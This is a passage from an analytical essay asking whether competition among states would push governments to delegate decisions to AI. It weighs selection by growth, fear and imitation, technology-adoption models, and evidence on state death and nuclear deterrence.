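Blume and Easley prove these results for complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, and find that they can fail when markets are incomplete. No government can insure itself against a revolution or a lost war, so world politics looks much more like the incomplete case. The theory needed repair even for complete markets, because Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, which had stated a sufficient condition for a trader's wealth share to fall to zero. The weather case still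 holds, since it follows directly from the law of large numbers, the rule that luck averages out over many trials.

### Too few states for luck to average out

World politics may not offer enough trials. Bendor and Shapiro (2018) argue in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries* that chance plays a larger part in world politics than in other fields of policy. There are few players, so the law of large numbers does not apply. The players are also tightly integrated organisations, in which a small shock can reach the top, and there is no authority above states to contain the damage.

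Prussia's own rise illustrates this. By the end of 1761 Frederick the Great was close to defeat by Austria, Russia and France. In January 1762 the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, who admired Frederick, made peace and handed back Russia's conquests. If Elizabeth had lived a year or two longer, Prussia might have become a minor state, and scholars might now be explaining why its militarism was a losing trait.

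The objection is serious, but having few competitors prevents selection from working only when there are also few rounds or the advantage is slight. The weather market has only two traders, and selection still works there because they bet thousands of times. Even after 108 days, though, the trader who overrates rain has about a one-in-seven chance of being the richer.

The same calculation can be done for states. Suppose A's lead in growth varies at random from year to year, typically by about four points either side of its average. If the average lead is one point, A has roughly a one in seven chance of having lost share after twenty years. After 64 years the chance falls to about one in forty. If the average lead is four points, A is almost certain to have gained share within twenty years. So selection by influence can outweigh ordinary bad luck among a handful of states if the advantage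 from delegating is large. It may not outweigh a disaster like the collapse of the Soviet Union, which undid decades of growth in a few years.

Having few states also makes it hard to know which trait was selected. The United States and China differ in size, age structure, alliances and many other ways. If one of them delegated more and also grew faster, the growth might have nothing to do with the delegation. Decisions would still pass to the state that delegates, so this hardly affects who steers the world. But it is a serious problem for the claim that rivalry forces delegation, because a government that saw its delegating rival pull ahead would have weak evidence that it should delegate too.

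Defining fitness as *expected* influence also causes difficulty when states gamble. Rendall compares great-power politics to the casino at Monte Carlo, where nobody plays at the top tables without staking a lot. Suppose that once a generation a policy either triples a state's output or cuts it to a tenth, with equal odds. On average, output rises by 55 per cent a generation. But a state that has one good generation and one bad one ends with three-tenths of what it began with, and over many generations that kind of decline is typical. A few very lucky states produce the high average. Among thousands of states, some of these would always be at the top, but with only two or three states, probably none of the gamblers would stay there. If delegation brings rapid growth along with a risk of catastrophic failure, it could give states high expected influence even though most that tried it would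 come to regret it.

### Policies that change faster than shares

The other objection rests on Rendall's own condition that traits be stable. A needs 68 years to reach 90 per cent even with a very large advantage, and few policies last that long. Within forty years of Moltke's complaint, Germany had been an empire, a republic, a dictatorship and two separate states. Rendall describes the United States as acting below its strength until the 1940s, then building the ideology and institutions of a normal great power during a single war. Technology policy can change even faster. States get most of their technology from abroad, and Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt it partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

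A single decision by one large state can outweigh two decades of selection. In the three-state example, if B raises its delegation from 0.2 to 0.5 at the outset, weighted delegation immediately rises by 0.12. That is the same increase A produced by annexing C, and slightly more than it produced through twenty years of faster growth. If A instead cuts its delegation from 0.8 to 0.5, weighted delegation falls by the same amount.

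Blume and Easley recognise the problem in markets. In an active financial market, wealth may change hands much faster than traders learn from one another, so shifts in wealth decide the outcome. In a small, slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from their neighbours faster than houses are sold, so the spread of ideas matters more. States look more like the Ithaca housing market, because their shares of world output move by a percentage point or so in a good year, while their officials read each other's reports every week.

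Rendall can partly defend his argument by choosing a more lasting trait. Strategic culture can outlast governments and even constitutions, as he thinks Russian imperialism has, although he adds that politics inside a state can select against such a trait. Perhaps the relevant trait is a general willingness to trade human control for power, which could persist for the decades that selection needs while the AI policies expressing it change. But this willingness would be harder to observe than a policy, and anyone who relied on it would have to show that it stayed the same while the policies changed.

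Delegation might also be easier to begin than to end. A state that refuses has to keep refusing under every new government, while a state that has dismissed its experienced officials may be unable to return to human decision-making even if it wants to. If a refusing state had a one in ten chance each decade of starting to delegate, and no way back, it would be slightly more likely than not to have switched by the time A reached 90 per cent in the faster case. Much of the effect that the argument attributes to unequal growth would then come from the permanence of delegation.

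## The case that fear and imitation do the work

In the three-state example, A raised weighted delegation by annexing C. B could raise it as much by changing one policy. Emulation could lead B's leaders, and then other governments, to make that change without selection.

Fear acts earlier than selection because a frightened government responds to a forecast, while selection affects a state after its policy has harmed it. The government can therefore change course before it has lost any wealth or territory, and even if it was never going to lose any.

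### Waltz on socialization

Waltz allowed for this in *Theory of International Politics*. He described *socialization* alongside competition. In socialization, members of a group reward one another for conforming and penalise those who don't, which makes their behaviour more alike. One of his examples is the Bolsheviks. Trotsky became foreign commissar in 1917 expecting to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. By 1922 Soviet diplomats were attending a European conference at Genoa and signing a treaty with Germany at nearby Rapallo. The Bolsheviks still believed in world revolution, but they needed trade and partners, and other governments would deal only with a state that practised ordinary diplomacy.

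Waltz also expected rivals to copy the military innovations of the most capable state, so that the main contenders' weapons and even their strategies would converge. Nuclear weapons did not change his mind about the system that produces this pressure. In 2000 he described changes of weaponry as big but said they had not transformed international politics.

### Wendt's two kinds of selection

Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), thinks Waltz left this half of his theory undeveloped and replaces Waltz's two terms with natural and cultural selection. Natural selection, in his sense, works by elimination. Cultural selection passes traits from one state to another through imitation and learning, so it depends on what leaders notice and believe.

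Wendt gives natural selection a large part in early history. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. But states have died so rarely since 1648 that Wendt thinks natural selection explains very little about what they are like now. Cultural selection can still explain this, and it is much quicker because leaders can copy a practice as soon as it seems to have worked, while natural selection needs many generations to change a population.

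He suspects that imitation caused much of the spread of aggression even in the violent early period. A state that saw a peaceable neighbour conquered could turn aggressive before it was attacked itself. On this account, one conquest can change the policy of a dozen surviving states, and a historian who counted only the eliminated states would miss most of the effect.

What leaders copy depends on what they regard as success. Wendt separates success in wealth and power from success in prestige, and argues that people set the standards for both. Conquest, for example, once brought rulers glory but now makes them pariahs. He also cites the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues, who found that states' institutions rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century, though the states didn't need this to survive. Automated administration could spread in the same way if governments came to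 see it as the mark of a modern state, or stall if they came to see it as a disgrace.

Governments can learn more from each other than which practices to copy. In Wendt's account, actors form their idea of themselves partly from how others treat them, so a government that others treat as an enemy tends to become one. If Washington assumes that Beijing would use any lead in AI to coerce it, and prepares accordingly, Beijing has reason to make the same assumption about Washington. The two governments would then be creating part of the competitive pressure they complain of, and could in principle reduce it.

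### When states copy and when they do not

Waltz's followers, the neorealists, hold that states must copy successful rivals or risk elimination. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, points out that many states copy late or only in part. He argues that vulnerability gives a state a reason to imitate the leading states or to counter them with its own innovation, but its ability to do either depends on how much money, manpower and effort its government can draw from society.

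*Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro, 2012) opens with China and Japan, which faced the same Western threat in the mid-nineteenth century. Both governments were afraid, but they responded very differently, so fear alone does not explain what they did. Japan's new rulers abolished the feudal domains after 1868, introduced conscription and modelled their army, navy and ministries on European ones. Chinese officials bought guns and built arsenals and shipyards, but the court kept the old examination system and left its armies under provincial command. Japan defeated China in 1895.

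How soon South American states copied European armies depended partly on how vulnerable they were. João Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) describes how Chile hired German officers in the 1880s to rebuild its army on Prussian lines. Argentina, which feared a war with Chile, followed about fifteen years later. Brazil had less to fear from either and waited until after the First World War, when it brought in the French.

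Even capable states sometimes see a threat and do little. *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing* (2025) criticises scholars who write as if state capacity turned directly into military strength and don't explain how.

### A government between its opponents and its rivals

Milner and Solstad formally model the pressure from abroad. They start from the fact that new technology hurts people whose skills or equipment suit older technology. These people cannot stop it by competing in the market, so they ask the government to block it and often succeed. The model shows when a government will overrule them.

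1. Two groups at home promise the government votes, money or other help, depending on how much it supports a new technology. Support, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and at low values the government actively blocks the technology. The model calls the opponents "firms" and the supporters "consumers", but the names could stand for any two camps.
2. The government chooses *s*, and the groups deliver what they promised. More support means more adoption, which makes the country stronger.
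3. With probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state. The other state's strength is a random draw from the range −*γ* to *γ*, with every value equally likely.
4. Each side escalates or backs down. If one is much stronger, the weaker backs down. If they are close, both escalate at some cost, and the stronger side has the better chance of winning.
5. Backing down or losing costs the government and both groups one unit each.

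When *γ* is large, strength is very unequal. Most rivals are either far too strong for the country or far too weak to threaten it, so a little more technology seldom changes the outcome. It does so more often when *γ* is small, because many rivals are then close in strength.

A small rise in *s* reduces the share of possible rivals that could make the country back down. It also increases the share that would back down themselves. Each share changes by the rise in *s* divided by 2*γ*. Since a dispute happens with probability *p*, the security gained from a little more support works out at *p*/2*γ* per unit, or *τ*/2, where

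*τ* = *p*/*γ*

Milner and Solstad call *τ* the competitiveness of the international system. The government and both groups want to avoid a defeat, so in equilibrium the government raises *s* until three times *τ*/2 equals the net loss at home from a little more of the technology, which is the opponents' loss minus the supporters' gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that this loss at home totals *s*². Then the government chooses *s* = 3*τ*/4. If *p* is 0.4 and *γ* is 2, then *τ* is 0.2 and support is 0.15. Doubling the chance of a dispute doubles support to 0.30. With no chance of a dispute, the government gives in to the opponents and blocks the technology entirely.

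Fear affects opponents of the technology as well as the government. As *τ* rises, they offer less to keep it out, because a defeat would hurt them too. If delegation to AI followed the same pattern, civil servants who stood to lose authority might stop resisting once they believed the alternative was yielding to a foreign power.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

The model predicts that countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. To test this, Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors, electricity and computers, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they measured the growth in use per head. They dropped a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not be counted as falling behind. They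 measured the concentration of power from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel.

States adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation from its average, a fairly ordinary change by historical standards, is associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent, or about 31 per cent faster growth. That is a larger effect than the estimates for war, civil war or a comparable change towards democracy. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a dispute with another country, increased the effect by about a fifth. This supports the explanation that governments adopt technology because they fear their rivals.

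They also used Granger tests to check whether the past of one series helps to predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Concentration helped to predict later adoption whether they looked back one year or up to four, but adoption did not help to predict later concentration. They acknowledge that this establishes an order in time and cannot prove a cause.

The evidence also comes from only a modest number of historical episodes, because the more than 80,000 observations share just 188 yearly values of concentration, which changes slowly except for jumps around the time of major wars. Anything else that changed during those episodes could account for part of the result.

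If the estimates are right, the response is quick. Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* includes a version of the worldwide test that accounts for the previous year's adoption. In that version, a lasting fall in concentration has about a fifth of its eventual effect at once and nearly nine-tenths within ten years. By comparison, State A in the earlier example needed 68 years of much faster growth to reach 90 per cent of world influence.

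Neither the article nor the appendix gives a separate estimate for the years after 1945, so neither directly tests whether nuclear weapons weakened the effect. The closest estimates are only suggestive. The main estimate is −0.336, where a more negative number means that concentration slows adoption more. The estimate for 1900 to 2000 is −0.270, and the one for the major powers alone is −0.267, with much more uncertainty. Milner and Solstad also find that technology use grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly during the Cold War than their other variables predict. Nuclear deterrence might have relaxed the pressure, but the Cold War differed from earlier periods in too many ways for this figure to show that it did.

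### Sweden's first railways

Milner and Solstad use a case study of Sweden to examine what politicians argued. Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts also failed, including two that Count Adolph Eugene von Rosen made with royal permission in the 1840s. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position.

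The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles from Stockholm. Sweden's parliament met the next month and soon approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later financed the railways as finance minister, compared them to fortifications. The government gave a colonel in the navy's engineering corps sweeping powers to plan the main lines with defence in mind. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

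Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made defence seem urgent. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and at first its politicians worried mainly about the indirect effects of a war between larger powers. Rendall describes Sweden as having dropped out of great-power competition, so a state can leave the contest for influence and still respond to fear. But the war also brought a boom in Swedish exports, which would have made railways more attractive and easier to afford. The parliamentary speeches show that fear was a persuasive argument, but not how much the investment depended on it.

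### What nuclear weapons change in the model

Milner and Solstad suggest in a footnote that *p* can also reflect how serious a dispute would be. *p* is then the sum, over all possible challenges, of each challenge's probability multiplied by its severity. They do not apply this to nuclear deterrence, so the following is an inference from their model, with invented numbers.

Suppose a state faces a 2 per cent chance of invasion, with severity 1. It also faces a 30 per cent chance of a lesser challenge, such as a trade embargo or a dispute over distant islands, with severity 0.1. Then

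*p* = 0.02 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.05

If the state acquires a secure second strike, an invader can no longer press on to conquest. Suppose this lowers the severity of invasion to 0.1. The lesser challenge is unchanged, because a threat to destroy cities over an embargo is hard to believe. *p* then falls to 0.032, and the pressure to adopt new technology falls by 36 per cent. For a state in Poland's position in 1791, with perhaps a 50 per cent chance of invasion, *p* would fall from 0.53 to 0.08, and most of the pressure would disappear.

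How much nuclear weapons reduce the pressure therefore depends on what the state feared. A great power that already thought invasion unlikely gains the least relief, since it mostly worried about lesser losses. Nuclear weapons might also make those lesser losses more likely, because two states that both feel safe from all-out war may press their smaller disputes harder.

The model also fits the United States and China imperfectly because it draws a rival at random from the whole system, whereas each of these governments knows which rival it is worried about. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may work less well for cutting-edge technology, such as the machinery for making computer chips. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep such technology from others, as the Soviet Union and the United States did to some extent with nuclear technology. The same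 concentration of power could make it easier for them to agree on limits to delegation.

### Leaders who fear falling behind

In 1931 Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Milner and Solstad quote his conclusion: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." He meant that the Soviet state would be destroyed. Germany invaded ten years later.

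American and Chinese leaders now use similar language about AI. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost, Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and said the country had to concentrate on competing to win. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to recognise where it lagged in AI and redouble its efforts. They feared losing a technological contest, and neither spoke of his country being destroyed. A secure second strike does little to calm a fear of falling behind in technology.

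Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a leader may talk about a rival out of fear or to justify something he wants. Stalin was demanding enormous sacrifices, and foreign danger was a good reason to give for them. Trump wanted American companies to build faster. But even a leader who mentions a rival only to justify what he wants expects his audience to be afraid of it.

### Mistaken fears and partial copies

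Fear puts pressure on a state only if its leaders believe there is a threat, so it cannot support the claim that every state must delegate control to AI. At most, it makes delegation likely among states whose leaders are frightened and able to act.

The fear may also be wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, *Sputnik*, in 1957, many American officials believed that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States. The American government still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. A mistaken fear can thus push even a nuclear power into an arms race, but better information can weaken that fear, as it cannot weaken an invading army.

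The larger difficulty is that a government can copy a technology without copying delegation. Milner and Solstad's twenty technologies are all physical things or services, and the two researchers say they did not study management practices or the spread of ideas. Sweden's railways gave its officials more decisions to make. In the model, fear pushes a government to delegate only if its leaders believe delegation adds strength beyond what the same machines would add under human control. If they think it adds nothing, they will keep people in charge however high *τ* is. The American and Chinese governments set such a limit in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though both countries were competing hard in AI.

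Japan's experience suggests that states may not always stop at copying weapons. Its leaders copied European institutions as well as guns because they had concluded that the guns were only part of the reason for Europe's strength. China tried to adopt the weapons while keeping most of its old system, and was defeated. If a state with AI-run ministries won a trade war or a military crisis, its rivals might decide that it won because of the way it made decisions.

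Governments would find it hard to check how much control a rival has handed to AI. Satellites can photograph the rival's data centres, and engineers can test its published models, but an outsider can seldom tell whether the official who signs an order has reviewed it or only approved what a machine proposed. A frightened government might overestimate how far its rival had delegated and hand over more control than the rival did. It might also see only the machines and buy them without handing over control.

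## What nuclear weapons have and have not protected states from

Governments respond to what they fear, and for most of modern history they had reason to fear conquest. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This includes annexation and some occupations that leave borders unchanged.

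### Which states died

Fazal counted 202 states between 1816 and 2003, of which 50 died, 35 by violence, according to Knowt's study notes on her article *State Death in the International System*. Her later book, *State Death*, uses a revised list of 207 states and finds 66 deaths, about fifty of them violent. She points out there that roughly half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Before 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as today.

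There have been very few violent state deaths since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out seven months later. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States wanted to replace their governments and did not seek their territory. Of these four states, only South Vietnam has not been restored.

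The main findings of Fazal's 2004 article are that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are much more likely to die than other states, and that a state's power is only tenuously related to its survival. In the estimates Knowt reports, a state's risk of violent death in any year after 1945 is about 6 per cent of what it was before, and a buffer state's risk is about 2.4 times that of other states.

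Buffer states die because their neighbours distrust each other. Each rival might prefer the country between them to stay independent, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone, so both have a reason to take it first. Seen this way, Poland died mainly because it lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. The *liberum veto* made it easier to partition, but the reforms of 1791 could not change its location.

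The weak link between power and survival undermines the elimination view even for the period when states died often. Elimination spreads a practice only if states without it die at a higher rate than states with it. If delegating to AI made states more powerful but power did little for survival, conquest would eliminate states that delegated about as often as states that refused to.

State death was also less permanent than the Polish case suggests. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

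Defenders of the elimination view have some replies. Fazal's data begin in 1816, after most of the European consolidation that Tilly described. With only 35 violent state deaths, a statistical test could miss a modest effect of power on survival. The measure of power combines population, soldiers, military spending and industry, so it is a poor guide to how well a state is governed. Strong states also attract strong enemies. Germany and Japan were among the most powerful states in 1940, and by the end of 1945 the Allies controlled the foreign policy of both.

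Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) repeated the test with a much wider definition of a state, one that includes "territorial contenders", which govern people and land without diplomatic recognition. Lemke also found no relation between strength and death, and found that states that won conflicts lasted no longer than others. The wider definition supplies many more deaths, so this result is harder to dismiss as an accident of a small sample.

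### Conquest became smaller

Conquest continued after 1945, but on a smaller scale. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. His former institute, the Dickey Center, summarises his findings in *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, challengers have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped to avoid a war, which Altman calls a fait accompli. His earlier article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), finds that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had recognised.

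The land in these disputes is often worth very little. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that states frequently seize it to be seen seizing it, and that some attempts begin with officers who hope to advance their careers. Losing a hill or an island may humiliate a government, but it does not replace the country's institutions.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented seizures of this kind. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear-armed submarines. In 1999 Pakistani troops took posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Ukraine occupied roughly a thousand square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Britain, India and Russia all fought back with conventional forces.

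### Why states without nuclear weapons also survive

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised nuclear protection to about thirty more. Most of the remaining 150 or so have neither, yet they too are now rarely eliminated. Deterrence by the victim therefore cannot explain most of the decline in eliminations.

Fazal attributes much of it to a norm against territorial conquest, meaning a shared standard of what states may do. Woodrow Wilson promoted this norm after the First World War, when the United States had finished its own westward expansion. Franklin Roosevelt later delayed an alliance with the Soviet Union because it wanted him to recognise its takeover of the Baltic states. The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the use of force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The United States had emerged from the war far stronger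 than its allies and treated enforcing the rule as a way to keep the world stable.

Some governments obey the norm against conquest because they want no more land, some because they cannot imagine taking it, and others because they expect punishment if they try. Fazal adds that trade let states get foreign resources without conquest, and that the Second World War and nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to avoid another such war. Nuclear weapons may therefore have protected states that never owned any, by making the great powers more careful about each other's allies and neighbours.

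*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, disputes the evidence for the norm. Lemke looked only at the developing world and found that deaths fell after 1945 among territorial contenders but not among sovereign states, though a norm about sovereignty should have protected recognised states first. He concludes that the earlier finding depends on including the developed world, which also contained most of the nuclear powers and most of America's allies. It is therefore the hardest place to separate the norm's effect from those of deterrence and American power.

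The causes matter because they could fail at different times. Fazal warned in her book that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out force to acquire Greenland, a territory of America's ally Denmark. A nuclear power can deter conquest itself even if the norm against conquest fails, but a country that relies on the norm needs other governments to respect and enforce it.

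Secure borders can also allow bad government to persist. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili, who argues that fixed borders freed the rulers of weak states from having to prepare for invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the border. This fits the elimination view's prediction that states with very different institutions can coexist once conquest becomes rare.

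### How much the nuclear record proves

The fact that no state has conquered a nuclear power is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. The nine present nuclear states have had their weapons for a combined total of almost 500 years. Since 1945, all states have existed for a combined total of roughly 12,000 years, with the four violent deaths listed above, or about one every 3,000 years. At that rate, there is about an 85 per cent chance that no nuclear state would have died even if the weapons made no difference. At the rate from 1816 to 1945, we would expect two or three of them to have died, but the rate has since fallen for all states.

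Peace between the great powers is better evidence. Before 1945 they had never gone much more than forty years without fighting one another. They have now avoided open war for more than seventy years, since the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought before China had the bomb. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that this peace did not require nuclear weapons, because the Second World War had already taught the great powers what another war would cost and the victors were content with what they had. His argument explains the first decades better than the later ones, when few leaders remembered the war and several crises nearly led to fighting.

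Statistical studies have not resolved the dispute. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that two nuclear states were far less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs were. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 and found no significant difference. They noted that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an absurd figure that a statistical model can produce when it has very few cases.

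Governments' behavior in a crisis is more informative. In 1991 a large coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Western powers in that coalition sent weapons and imposed sanctions but kept their own troops out. Fazal notes that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, and she thinks defending the norm against conquest is probably not worth a third world war. Western leaders also cited the risk of a world war at the time. Nuclear weapons evidently do deter states from fighting a nuclear power directly, though Russia's size would have made them hesitate anyway.

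### The Soviet Union's death without conquest

In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads, some on submarines and mobile launchers, so no enemy could have disarmed it. By the end of the year it had broken into fifteen states, although no foreign army had invaded.

By 1990, the Soviet economy had been losing ground for nearly two decades. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output rose from 35 per cent of American output in 1950 to about 43 per cent in 1973, then fell to 34 per cent in 1990. Its share of world output fell from 9.4 per cent in 1973 to 7.3 per cent in 1990. The CIA estimated that Soviet growth slowed from around 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to around 2 per cent in the early 1980s. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer calculated in 1995 that, after allowing for investment and education, Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in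 the world.

The Soviet Union also spent heavily on defence. The CIA estimated its military spending in the 1980s at 15 to 17 per cent of output, and some later estimates are higher. The United States spent about 6 per cent of a much larger economy. The Soviet figures are uncertain, because Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs and even the leadership lacked a proper account of the total.

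Soviet officers worried about technology too, even though their country could already destroy the United States with nuclear weapons. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers. American children had them at home, he said, while many offices in his own ministry had none. He thought the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

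Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that Soviet economic decline made the contest with the West too expensive to continue. The cost of isolation was also rising, because Western companies had begun to spread research and production across many countries, and Soviet industry could not join them. On this account, even conservatives in Moscow came to accept that the country had to retrench, and Gorbachev's new ideas about foreign policy appealed to them partly because the old policy had become unaffordable.

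Economic failure explains why Moscow withdrew from the Cold War much better than it explains why the Soviet Union broke up. A poor country can reduce its army and give up its empire without dissolving itself. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the richest republics, were the first to press for independence. In March 1991 the much poorer Central Asian republics voted by more than 90 per cent to keep a renewed union. If economic failure had been enough to break up the state, the poorest republics should have been the keenest to leave.

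Nationalism explains this order better. The political scientist Mark Beissinger traced thousands of protests for *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002). He found that success in one republic encouraged movements in others, even where independence had seemed absurd a few years earlier. The Baltic peoples still remembered losing their states to Stalin in 1940. In December 1991, more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, which ended any serious hope of saving the union.

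But national grievances had existed for decades, and Soviet governments had suppressed them. Archie Brown, an Oxford historian of Soviet politics, stresses Mikhail Gorbachev's choices in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996). Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections in 1989, which let nationalists speak publicly and then win office. He also refused to use force on the scale his predecessors had. Growth of 2 per cent was disappointing but not a collapse, and Brown has argued that the reforms caused the crisis more than they resulted from it. Another general secretary might have kept the Soviet system going for years.

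Brooks and Wohlforth could reply that the party chose a reformer because of economic decline, and they are probably right that decline narrowed his choices. Each explanation seems to account for a different step. Economic decline made the old course unattractive, Gorbachev chose an unusually open way to change it, and nationalists used the opportunity to secede. If either of the last two steps had come later, the Soviet Union might have survived into the twenty-first century, poorer and less important.

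The arsenal may even have made the retreat easier. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons made it less risky for Gorbachev to give up Eastern Europe, because the Soviet Union no longer needed a belt of territory to absorb an invasion. In the 1990s Russian output fell by about 40 per cent, and in 1996 the army lost a war to separatists in Chechnya, yet no outside power tried to take Russian land. Nuclear weapons kept foreign armies out of Russia when it was very weak, but they had not stopped Lithuanians from voting for independence.

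The Soviet case is a problem for both sides of the displacement argument. It shows that a secure second strike does not guarantee survival, since the Soviet Union had one and still fell behind and ceased to exist. But falling behind did not end the Soviet state directly, as conquest would have. Its leaders first had to decide that the gap mattered, and then choose a remedy that loosened their hold on the country.

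### North Korea's survival without growth

North Korea has fallen much further behind than the Soviet Union ever did. The Bank of Korea estimates that South Korea's national income was about sixty times the North's in 2023. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand North Koreans, out of a population of a little over twenty million, but the same family has ruled throughout.

Nuclear weapons explain only part of North Korea's survival, since it did not test one until 2006. It survived its worst years with artillery in range of Seoul, and China preferred it to a unified Korea allied with the United States. China and the United States have each helped to keep the other from taking North Korea, although its position as a buffer between rivals should have put it in unusual danger.

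At home, North Korea's government did the opposite of what Gorbachev did. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, in a 2010 article, describe how the Kims isolated the population, rewarded a small elite and punished whole families for disloyalty. North Korea also has one dominant nationality, so it had no republics that could leave. Both differences support the explanations of state death based on leadership and nationalism over a purely economic one. A government can be far poorer than its rivals and survive if it is willing to impose hardship on its people and able to stop them from resisting.

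North Korea is also nearly irrelevant to the world economy. Its influence comes mostly from its weapons and the trouble it can cause, such as by sending troops to help Russia retake Kursk. It is a clear example of Rendall's distinction between surviving and counting for something. The case shows that a state can survive with very little economic success, though it doesn't suggest that a state that keeps humans in charge would have to be as poor or as cruel.

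### Russia's war as a test

Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and nobody seriously thinks a neighbour could conquer it. Yet it pressed Ukraine to abandon an agreement with the European Union in 2013, annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the whole country in 2022. Vladimir Putin had said as early as 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state". A bold reading of Waltz and Jervis might suggest that a secure deterrent ends competition, but if it did, Moscow could have ignored which trade bloc Ukraine joined. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier among recent violations of the norm against conquest, because its target was an entire sovereign country.

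Some scholars, Mearsheimer among them, blame the enlargement of NATO, which Russian leaders said threatened their security. If those leaders feared that missile defences close to Russia would weaken its deterrent, the war would be a poor test, because they would not have thought the deterrent secure. Their later behaviour makes this less likely. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, the alliance's land border with Russia more than doubled, yet Russia moved troops away from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine, which a government that expected an invasion would hardly have done. Putin may also have feared that a successful democracy next door would encourage opposition at home, but nuclear weapons do not protect against that either.

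A state that is safe from conquest may still fight for influence, and its nuclear arsenal can make the attempt safer by discouraging other powers from intervening. Russia invaded Ukraine, but its arsenal did not win it the influence it sought. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves and armed Ukraine, and Finland and Sweden gave up decades of neutrality or non-alignment to join NATO. Russia was not conquered, but it lost influence over much of Europe.

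Russia's war in Ukraine alone cannot show how often states with secure arsenals still seek more influence. But the United States and the Soviet Union also competed for allies in Asia, Africa and Latin America for forty years after both had nuclear weapons. If leaders with secure arsenals expected delegation to AI to bring their states more influence, they would have at least as much reason to want it as Russia's leaders had to want Ukraine.

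### What deterrence covers

All of this assumes that arsenals remain secure.

A secure nuclear deterrent gives its owner strong protection against:

- conquest or annexation of the whole country;
- occupation by a foreign army that replaces its government and institutions;
- direct attack by another great power, though the evidence here is less certain.

It gives little or no protection against:

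- small seizures of land, as in the Falklands, Kashmir and Kursk;
- slow growth and a falling share of world output;
- sanctions, frozen reserves and exclusion from foreign technology;
- the loss of allies, or neighbours who join a rival's alliance;
- secession, revolution and dissolution;
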